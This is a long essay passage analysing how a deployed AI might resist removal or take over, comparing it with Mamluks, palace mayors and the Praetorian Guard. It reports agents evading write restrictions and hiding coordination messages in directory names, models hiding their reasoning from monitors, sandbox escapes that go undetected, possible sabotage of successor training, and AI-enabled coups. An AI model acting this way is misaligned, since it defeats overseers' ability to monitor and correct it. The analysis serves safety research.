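Users' attachment to a particular model has also led a company to restore it after withdrawing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period, though businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept it. Many ChatGPT users protested, some because the change had disrupted how they worked and others because they felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within a week.

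In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found both practical dependence and emotional attachment. Lai also found that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective campaign. The posts are a good record of what protesters felt, but not of how many users felt the same, since contented users seldom post about it.

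Users liked GPT-4o partly for its agreeable manner, which OpenAI already considered a problem. In April 2025, the company had withdrawn a GPT-4o update because it made the model flatter users and endorse what they said too readily. A trait that developers consider a fault can therefore lead users to defend a system, even if the system hasn't planned for this.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for about six months, then retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could mean hundreds of thousands of people. They protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

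### Whether rival models make removal cheap

Substitutes made removal easier in 2026. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and by September the Pentagon could also use models from Google and xAI. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. Buying from several suppliers resembles how rulers who fear a coup divide their forces among rival commands.

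A substitute has to fit the same work, though. Forrester advises companies to test replacements before they need them, because models behave differently and switching requires engineering. One Pentagon official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. When an institution removes an AI, much of what it loses is this kind of connection, which doesn't come with a new supplier's model.

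The larger limitation is that the substitute is also an AI. Suppose an institution thinks its present system has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous and a rival's system has a 20 per cent chance. With L at 100, switching lowers the expected loss by 10, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 5. Doing without AI altogether would lower the expected loss by 30 but cost 40. The institution will therefore switch but keep using AI, with a 20 per cent chance that the new system is dangerous. If the suspicion is about how all leading developers train their models, the two chances are nearly equal and switching barely lowers the expected loss. Competition between suppliers therefore protects an institution much less against a fault that the models share than against a fault in one model.

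Switching systems also discards what users have learned about the old one's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, might rise a little at first. Staff would look for the mistakes Claude used to make while its replacement made different ones.

### RAND's three last resorts

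In all these cases, somebody could switch the model off or uninstall it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, considers what governments could do if copies of a hostile AI had spread to computers around the world and nobody could remove them one by one. Vermeer examines three options and is not confident that any would work.

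| Option | Expected effect | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue copies or crowd them out of the computers they use | Uncertain, since the programs would have to outmatch the rogue AI | They would take over machines that people need, and might themselves escape control |
| Shut down the internet worldwide | Probably partial, because thousands of separately run networks would have to cooperate and copies could keep running on local machines | Loss of payments, supply chains and emergency communications |
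| Explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics | Uncertain, since equipment varies in how well it withstands a pulse and one explosion covers only part of the globe | Long power failures, many indirect deaths, and a risk that another nuclear state takes the explosions for an attack |

The damage from the second and third options depends on how much of ordinary life runs on the networks governments would destroy. A country that still uses cash and paper records could survive a month without the internet much better than one that has given both up. Deployed AI adds to the damage, because the data centres that host a rogue copy may also host the systems that schedule hospital surgery. In the removal rule, this raises C towards L. If removing the AI would do 90 units of damage and leaving it in place would do 100, a government would have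 to be more than 90 per cent sure before acting. It would also need a way to give the order, and some players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise doubted that the telephone system would still be safe to use.

Vermeer's options are meant for a rebel AI that has spread beyond anyone's control. An employer can simply revoke an AI insider's credentials, but if the AI had already secretly copied itself elsewhere, the employer would still need options like Vermeer's.

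### Officials who kept acting on faulty findings

Reliance on an AI protects it by raising C. People who defer to the AI also protect it by keeping q low, because they accept its output without checking and so never collect the evidence that would make them suspicious.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, along with an AI assistant they could consult. Unknown to the participants, the researchers had set the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the assistant made people more confident even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved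 their performance but did not eliminate the pattern. These were short puzzles with little at stake. An official who must sign a decision might be more careful, or might have less time to check the AI's answer.

Experience with AI helps people avoid relying on it too much, but the improvement isn't steady. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with an AI's help. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of government officials, a short training course could make them defer to AI more.

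Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't special to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three from the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But a deployed AI can give the same faulty advice in thousands of cases, far more than one bad expert would handle.

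The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits that may have made them warier than usual. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed each high-scoring application but received no explanation of the score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that many repay tens of thousands of euros. The model was only one cause. Fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents at once, and officials read the law as requiring full repayment after even a small mistake. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, warned in a memo that it was acting unlawfully, but her superiors did nothing. The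 government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software, with no machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. A person might be out of work from July to December, correctly report no income, then find a job and earn A$26,000 between January and June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the software would assign A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and could calculate a debt that did not exist. The person then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

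Between 2015 and 2019 the scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled against it in several cases. The government neither appealed nor changed its practice, and few people heard of his rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The averaging continued until a Federal Court case ended it in November 2019.

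Deference explains the behavior of the Dutch reviewers better than that of the senior Australian officials. A reviewer who sees only a high score can do little except trust it. The Australian officials had legal advice in writing, so q was already high for anyone who had read it, but stopping the scheme meant giving up the large savings they had promised the government. Both systems stayed in use for years after an insider objected, even though neither had aims of its own to protect. A misaligned AI could benefit from these existing habits.

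### Profit, attachment and trust

How long people resist the removal of an AI depends partly on their reasons. Those who profit from a system usually defend their income rather than the system. Palantir, whose contracts for Maven were potentially worth more than $1 billion, moved Maven to other models, and Lockheed announced that it would follow the government's direction. An institution can buy off such defenders with a substitute or compensation, except for the developer, which loses the business to whoever supplies the substitute. Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's decision, though it was also defending the limits it had set on surveillance and weapons.

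Attachment is harder to overcome by offering a better model, because people miss the particular model they lost. Users attached to GPT-4o had GPT-5 from the first day and still wanted GPT-4o. But they had influence mainly as customers, and OpenAI overruled them once there were few enough of them. Attached users would protect an AI more effectively if they included the people who decide whether to remove it.

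Trust in an AI matters most inside institutions. The Pentagon's career IT staff objected to losing Claude because, as one contractor told Reuters, they had finally made operators comfortable with AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. These people have access and authority, and they believe that keeping the system serves the institution. A long run of good work would be enough for a misaligned AI to win their support without recruiting them.

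Their support is also the easiest to lose, because it depends on a belief about the system that evidence could disprove. The security experts who signed Stamos's letter did so after hearing that Amazon's discovery was minor. Anthropic would probably have lost most of those signatures almost immediately if evidence had emerged that Fable 5 had been planting flaws in its users' code.

Some of the delay at the Pentagon came less from Claude's merits than from guesses about who would win. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would slow its phase-out, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. They were acting as fence-sitters, people with power who wait to see which side will win before choosing one.

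## Slave soldiers, palace guards and chief ministers compared with deployed AI

Officials who trust an AI can delay its removal, but a servant needs more than delay to take power. Rulers have often depended on guards and ministers they could not safely dismiss, and some of those servants took over the state or chose who would run it. How much power they gained depended largely on what they had besides the ruler's trust.

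### The Mamluks and the killing of Turanshah

A Mamluk (the Arabic word means "one owned") was a slave whom a ruler bought abroad and trained as a soldier. The Abbasid caliphs relied on such troops from the ninth century. Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* explains that slaves from distant, non-Muslim peoples had no ties to local factions and owed their position to their buyer, so in theory they would be loyal. Their owners also kept them away from the local population to prevent divided loyalties. But isolation and competitive training taught them to look down on and fear civilians, and many came to see themselves as a caste that deserved a large share of the state's money. Few regimes managed to confine their slave soldiers to soldiering, and some rulers ended up as figureheads.

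Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought more than a thousand Mamluks as a bodyguard because his relatives were quarrelling and his army was divided. He died in 1249, during an invasion by Louis IX of France. The Mamluks defeated the French and captured Louis. When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to claim the throne, he made it clear that he planned to replace his father's officers with his own men. The officers killed him on 2 May 1250.

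Al-Salih had trained these men to be loyal to him, and their loyalty did not pass to his heir, Turanshah. Turanshah threatened their careers just after they had saved the kingdom and before his own men were in place. In Petry's account, the officers acted out of alarm at the prospect of demotion rather than from a long-standing plan to rule Egypt.

The officers still lacked a claim to the throne. They considered offering it to a prince of the old dynasty, then chose al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had granted land to some of their regiments. Rival regiments insisted on a member of the dynasty, so when an officer named Aybak became sultan, he had to share the title with a prince from it. Aybak was murdered in 1257, and Shajar al-Durr was murdered within a week. In 1260 a group of officers killed Sultan Qutuz weeks after he led them to victory over the Mongols. One of them, Baybars, took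 the throne and built a state that lasted until 1517.

### The mayors of the palace and the Praetorian Guard

The mayors of the palace moved far more slowly. They managed the household of the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in much of what is now France, Belgium and western Germany. The job gave them access to the king and a say in who received royal land, and they used both to build a following among the nobles. In 687 one mayor, Pippin of Herstal, defeated his main rivals, and his family dominated the kingdom from then on. When the king died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel did not appoint another and ruled alone for four years.

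Charles's sons put a Merovingian back on the throne in 743, probably because other nobles were resisting them. In 751 one of the sons, also called Pippin, obtained the pope's approval, sent the king to a monastery and took the crown. The family had reason to be patient, because about a century earlier rivals had executed an ancestor's brother, the mayor Grimoald, for putting his own son on the throne. Most stories about the weakness of the last Merovingians come from writers loyal to Pippin's descendants and are probably exaggerated, but nobody doubts that the mayors commanded the armies.

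Rome's Praetorian Guard had armed force but no administration. It was the emperor's bodyguard and made up most of the troops in the capital, so it could kill him long before the frontier legions could help. In AD 41 some of its officers murdered Caligula. The guardsmen proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and he gave each of them several years' pay. In 193 they killed Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline, and gave the empire to Didius Julianus after he outbid a rival. Julianus ruled for 66 days. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the Danube legions, dismissed the whole Guard and replaced it with his own soldiers.

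A few of the Praetorian Guard's commanders became emperor, as Macrinus did in 217, but the Guard as a body never governed. Its members wanted pay and privileges, and they needed an emperor to provide them. An AI that could disable a government's systems but couldn't run a country would have similar power.

### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a 2025 essay, presents the events of 1250 as a precedent for AI takeover. It argues that Egypt's rulers created a class of capable servants, trained them for ten to fifteen years to be loyal, and lost the state to them anyway. As safeguards, the rulers had also barred a Mamluk's sons from becoming Mamluks and taken back his land when he died. The essay compares these limits to those on a language model, whose influence ends with its context window, the stretch of text it can consider at one time. It concludes that the Mamluks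 needed only to be better at their jobs than anyone else and to act together in a crisis, not to be superintelligent.

Petry's history supports the essay's main lesson, that loyalty at the start doesn't guarantee loyalty later. It also suggests that Egypt's experience wasn't unusual, since few regimes kept their slave soldiers under control. It gives less support to the essay's picture of servants who quietly gathered power until they could act. The officers cooperated long enough to kill Turanshah, but within months they were quarrelling over who should replace him.

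The essay is partly a joke, and according to a footnote, readers should not conclude that deploying AI agents is like owning slave soldiers. Some readers objected to its cheerful ending, in which Cairo flourished under Mamluk rule. Mamluk officers lived on revenue from land that peasants farmed, so they had a reason to keep the peasants alive. AI systems that could do all the work themselves would have no such reason, and people would have to hope that the systems cared about them. Others asked whether one AI or many would rule, since a fight among several could badly harm people whichever won.

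*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney 2013) provides better evidence about slave soldiers. It compares how long rulers lasted in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but those of Christian kings then grew longer relative to those of Muslim sultans. The paper links this to how rulers raised armies. European kings depended on local lords, who could bargain for limits on royal power, and these limits were associated with greater stability. Sultans who bought soldiers abroad needed local notables less, so the notables had less bargaining power.

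This argument is about the people whom the slave soldiers replaced, and it doesn't prove that slave soldiers were more likely to kill their masters. An agency that hands its work to AI may likewise lose staff who could have objected to a bad order, and that loss would matter even if the AI were perfectly loyal. The comparison can't isolate the effect of slave soldiers, because the two regions also differed in other ways, including their rules of succession. But reigns were short once the Mamluks themselves ruled Egypt, which by the essay's count had 47 sultans in 267 years, an average of 5.7 years each.

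### What a deployed AI lacks

All these servants had soldiers. Most of them also had a recognised place in society and an income that their followers could share.

| | Mamluk officers | Mayors of the palace | Praetorian Guard | AI deployed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Their own regiments | Noble followers and the royal army | Main garrison of the capital | None |
| Legal standing | Freedmen who could hold high office | Nobles in the kingdom's highest office | Soldiers with pay and privileges | None |
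| Property | Land grants | Large family estates | Pay and gifts | None of its own |
| How a superior could remove them | Dismissal, exile or killing | Dismissal or war | A larger army | Revoking access, retraining, restoring an earlier version, deletion |

Deployed AI differs most from slave soldiers and palace guards in lacking armed force. Thomas Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, is a closer parallel than any Mamluk. For about 14 years he handled most of the business of English government and knew far more about it than the king. He had no army, and when he failed to get Henry's marriage annulled in 1529, the king dismissed him and took much of his property. His command of the paperwork gave him great influence, but only while Henry wanted him there. To resist removal, an AI in the same position would have to win over people with weapons or gain control of weapons itself.

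Property matters because it can be used to pay supporters. Even the Mamluks held theirs on conditions. Blaydes writes that they controlled most of Egypt's arable land as a group and gave individuals temporary, revocable grants. An AI's permissions can also be revoked, but by people outside any group the AI might form, whereas a Mamluk's grant came from other Mamluks. The lack of legal standing is easier to get around. The officers of 1250 relied on a widow and a prince for legitimacy, and an AI could work through a minister who signs what it drafts.

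Developers can also retrain an AI to change its goals, whereas a sultan like Turanshah could threaten his officers but couldn't change what they wanted. Developers can do this without warning, so it need not cause the kind of alarm that led Turanshah's officers to kill him. An institution loses this advantage if it announces the change in advance, as the Pentagon did when it gave itself six months to remove Claude.

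Copying also helps the developer, who can run copies of a model through as many staged crises as they like to see when it would turn on them. A sultan couldn't repeatedly stage a false succession crisis to test his guards. The test is only useful if the model can't tell that it is staged. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, suspicion of being evaluated appeared in the written reasoning in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of the episodes examined from real use of Codex. The models often mistook real work for a test, but they could clearly tell the two apart to some extent.

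Restoring an earlier version removes a fault only if the fault is recent, and deletion works only if the developer knows where all the copies are. Developers who do know can act fast. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, left on public websites, mostly a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI had apparently given them a timed research task with permission to read the internet but not to write on it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out, probably because the company stepped in.

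The agents that attacked Hugging Face were harder to stop. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages, since training runs in May. OpenAI took the compromised store offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on 8 July agents began leaving messages there again, this time hidden in directory names. Closing one channel evidently did not stop the agents from looking for another.

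### Reading an AI's reasoning

Sultans and other rulers could judge their guards only by what the guards did and what informers reported. An AI's overseers can often read its chain of thought as well. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of what GPT-6 Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their reasoning. It also says it blocks internal use of a model until the model has been through an alignment evaluation.

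The advantage is shrinking, however. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 2 December, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI doing something undesirable. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested on mathematics problems without showing its working, solved ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had only managed problems that would take the student about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the difference is too large to be explained by their imprecision.

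Models have also become better at controlling what they do write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's figures for how often models followed instructions to modify their reasoning in passages of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. AISI found that models still struggle to leave out a topic over tens of thousands of words. Models were asked to do these things in the tests, so the results don't measure how often they hide things unasked.

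In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but the model still refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

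AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one frontier agent review another's actions and reasoning. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19 per cent of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it could also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51 per cent. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. One possible explanation is that a fluent justification made the monitor less suspicious, much as the Hugging Face agents' reasoning had swayed METR's AI analyst. AISI also points to the risk that models from one family share blind spots, a problem similar to that of a sultan who relied on a guard's cousin to spy on the guard.

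Today's overseers can still see far more than Turanshah could. In other published tests, reading a model's reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But AI models became noticeably harder to read within a year, whereas guards' minds became no harder to read between 1250 and 1260. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect this trend in AI to continue as OpenAI builds more intelligent systems. They found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning. They acknowledge that their measures are imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor could catch a model, but AISI's tests point the same way.

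### Whether copies conspire more easily than people

Human plotters must recruit others, and anyone they approach might inform on them. If each person approached has a 5 per cent chance of informing, independently of the others, a plot that needs ten people stays secret 60 per cent of the time and one that needs forty only 13 per cent. Copies of one model, however, would probably mostly make the same choice in the same circumstances, whether to join the plot or report it. A conspiracy among copies is therefore more likely either to include nearly all of them or to fail at once. Developers can use this similarity, because a single copy that reliably reports such approaches is good evidence that the others would too.

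Shared training alone doesn't produce a shared purpose. The Mamluk officers had the same kind of training, many of them under the same master, and still killed one another over posts that only one man could hold. Baybars turned on Sultan Qutuz after Qutuz refused him the governorship of Aleppo.

The Hugging Face agents seem to have been much less selfish than most palace conspirators. Mother Jones quotes one agent's reasoning as including the line "We should obey collective". The agent stalled for a while, then apparently was persuaded to run an experiment that made it fail its own task. Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, called such behaviour "rational sacrifice" and thought the agents' focus on the group was among the most striking findings.

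But those agents had an easier problem than the Mamluks. They mostly wanted information about how the test was scored, and an agent that shares information still has it. Their cooperation is therefore weaker evidence of how they would decide who gets something that only one of them could have. Wijk and colleagues also count about 500 agents on the message board that never took part in the attack, including at least one that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious.

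Whether copies of a model would conspire depends largely on what their aims refer to. If every copy wants the same thing for the world, such as more green tea, they have no reason to fight over which of them holds power. If each wants its own task to succeed, they are rivals whenever their tasks conflict, even though their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are identical. For example, two copies negotiating for opposite sides of a contract have reason to deceive each other. So copies can probably conspire more easily than people when their aims are about the world, but identical weights don't guarantee such aims. Identical weights aren't necessary for cooperation either, since the Hugging Face agents came from more than one model.

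### Training the next generation

The rule that kept Mamluks' sons out of the corps was meant to stop them from founding dynasties. Because of it, the corps had to keep buying and training new slaves, and once Mamluks controlled the state, they controlled that process too. Baybars spent his early years as sultan enlarging the corps and training it rigorously. An incumbent group that selects and trains its own replacements can keep power long after its present members are dead.

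Because laboratories use AI in their own research, a model may write some of its successor's training data, grade the successor's answers, or design the tests used to judge whether the successor is safe. Any of these could influence the successor's goals, even if people make every release decision. AISI has tested Claude models for this danger. In one evaluation, it gives a model safety research to do, such as adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models, and checks whether the model sabotages the work. In another, it has the model take over partway through an attempt at sabotage and checks whether the model continues it. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research is the closest thing to a real case, although OpenAI found no strategy behind it.

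The Mamluks gained control of recruitment only after they had taken the state. AI already helps build its successors while people still own the laboratories. Its position is weaker than the Mamluks' because people pay for the chips and can inspect the work or cancel the project. But by helping to build its successors, an AI could influence them without a coup.

Control of recruitment helped the Mamluks as a class more than it helped any individual Mamluk. A new sultan would replace his predecessor's senior men with his own, then bring in young recruits beneath them. A model has an even harder problem, because the next model may have different aims. To keep its own aims in power, a model would have to pass them on reliably, and its developers have been trying and failing to do that with their aims. If each generation had a 90 per cent chance of inheriting the aims of the last, those aims would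 survive ten generations only 35 per cent of the time. The odds would improve if a model understood training better than its developers did.

Traits can also pass unintentionally from one model to the next. Pachocki and colleagues found that training on data written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. A laboratory that uses its current model to write training data for the next one may therefore produce a successor that is harder to monitor, even if the current model is loyal.

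## Takeovers that fit neither picture

Coups and rebellions are both attempts to take power, but a model that accidentally passes its traits to its successor gains influence without attempting anything. If AI systems could gain decisive power through many such accidents and lawful decisions, classifying every takeover as a coup or a rebellion would leave out an important case. The classification also works badly when people carry out a coup and an AI benefits from it.

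### Losing power without a seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever plots against it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't treat them too badly.
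3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, and a state that supports the unemployed gains leverage over them.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

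Competition drives the process. A company whose staff check every decision is slower than a rival whose staff don't, so careful companies lose business, and governments face similar pressure from other states. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks, and elections can continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams win but their work reflects human values less well, the process can begin while people still hold every job.

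The best historical evidence for the third step comes from rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Their rulers depend less on ordinary citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Because the beneficiaries of the oil are still human, rentier states are better evidence that AI could concentrate power in a few people than that all humans could lose it.

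One critic in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar objection. The critic expected AI-run companies to return most of their profits to shareholders, who could then spend the money however they liked. If people were starving while the state built monuments to AI, the critic argued, a politician could surely win votes by promising to stop. The critic wanted a simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AI systems in power instead of shareholders or dictators. A co-author was sympathetic but still thought serious disempowerment possible, and added that a gradual loss of influence matters partly because it makes a takeover more likely.

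Another critic doubted that the scenario could happen if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user intends, because people could then ask a trustworthy adviser where things were heading and what to do about it. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author replies that good advisers might not solve problems of collective action. If several governments in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to be the first to make threats they couldn't withdraw. The co-author isn't certain, and thinks the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Advice alone isn't always enough. For example, a company that keeps a dangerous AI because most of the benefit of removing it would go to others needs a binding agreement with them.

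Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual scenarios implausible because nearly every feedback in them makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people would fight back, because they act on what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and the belief that AI is about to take over could likewise cause political upheaval before any AI is able to take over.

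This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would progress smoothly, but it is less clear that the upheaval would restore human control. The users who protested in 2025 wanted OpenAI to bring an AI model back. Kulveit and colleagues worry that states with AI-run police could predict and suppress resistance. Opposition is more likely to succeed while institutions still employ people who can do the work without AI.

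### Does a coup need a crime and a plotter?

A coup, as defined here, requires a crime and a plotter. A slow transfer of power may involve neither, in which case it isn't a coup, but it can still end in a takeover if people can't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country that hands its administration to AI but keeps enough trained officials to reverse the decision hasn't reached that point.

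*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI could disempower people. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate people by undermining people's ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise people by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Coups and rebellions are routes to domination, but disenfranchisement can happen without anyone giving orders.

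The crime matters to defenders because it's how they know when to act. An officer who sees tanks outside parliament knows it's time to decide whose orders to follow. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people might lose their agency without any "clear, dramatic moment". They might even feel relieved, because their decisions would seem to be getting easier.

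*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking who belongs to decisive coalitions, the groups whose members can settle a matter between them. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form one. If AI systems took three seats, they could decide without the two humans, who could decide nothing without an AI. Humans can also lose control of an institution when it automates them out of a decision or lets AI choose the options. Boudreaux considers letting AI choose the options the most subtle of these routes. Counting seats wouldn't reveal it, since all five board members could still be human.

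Boudreaux therefore suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision each AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that the advice has improved or that people have stopped checking it. An organisation could find out which by slipping some deliberately bad recommendations into the queue. Setting limits on delegation in advance would also help, because each further delegation will probably look reasonable when somebody proposes it.

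A plot may also form late in a slow transfer of power. The mayors of the palace dominated the Frankish kingdom for decades before one of them took the crown. Institutions could similarly give AI a commanding position for good reasons, and a later model with different aims could then easily use that position to seize power. Gradual disempowerment and an insider's coup would then be stages of the same takeover.

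### Human coups carried out with AI

Some takeovers involve a crime plotted by a human rather than an AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how one person or a small group could seize a state using AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. An AI workforce loyal to a single leader could replace them. In one of the report's examples, a government under military pressure rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey illegal orders that could enable a coup.

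AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company who had replaced the staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation would do the same to the one after. Eventually the army might buy robots that pass its security tests and later carry out a coup for the head of the company.

Finally, a few people could have AI capabilities that nobody else can match and use them to design new weapons in secret or break into the army's autonomous systems. Of the three factors, only this one doesn't require institutions such as the government and the army to deploy AI first. The plotters might not need to control all the armed forces, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest from intervening.

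A company head who seizes power using the army's robots is hard to classify. He or she is outside the state apparatus and so looks like a rebel, but the takeover uses the state's own forces. China's revolutionaries of 1911 had to get into the New Army themselves, whereas the company head could have an insider's means without joining the army. A president who used loyal robots to stay in power illegally would be staging a self-coup, which Davidson and colleagues count as a coup but the narrower definition excludes.

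Davidson and colleagues say their analysis doesn't rest on strong assumptions about whether developers can align AI. Much of it does apply to an AI that acts for itself, especially the part about secret loyalty. A misaligned AI that helped train its successors could pass on its own aims as easily as a chief executive's, and an army testing the robots might be unable to tell the difference. But a human plotter has to give an instruction at some point, and auditors may find a trace of it in the training data or the code, whereas misaligned aims that arose by accident involve no such instruction.

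The concern about a loyal AI workforce applies only partly to AI takeover, because an AI that faithfully serves a president isn't pursuing its own aims. But the president has dismissed the people who might have refused an order, so they can't help if the AI's loyalty turns out to be false. The remedy for exclusive access applies least well. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI among several independent parties, which makes it harder for one of them to dominate the others but protects them much less if the AI they share is plotting the takeover.

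A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone might stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI could then take power for itself. They think people are less likely to attempt this with an obviously misaligned system, so the risk is greater with one that seems trustworthy.

An AI that helped a human seize power and then displaced them would avoid much of the risk of launching its own coup. The human would give the orders, be familiar to the army and probably take the blame if the coup failed. If it succeeded, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. If that happened, the AI would have to displace one person with nobody to help them, instead of a whole government. A misaligned AI would therefore have reason to encourage an ambitious leader, so preventing human coups is useful even to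 people who worry only about AI.

### Overthrow and the theory of agents

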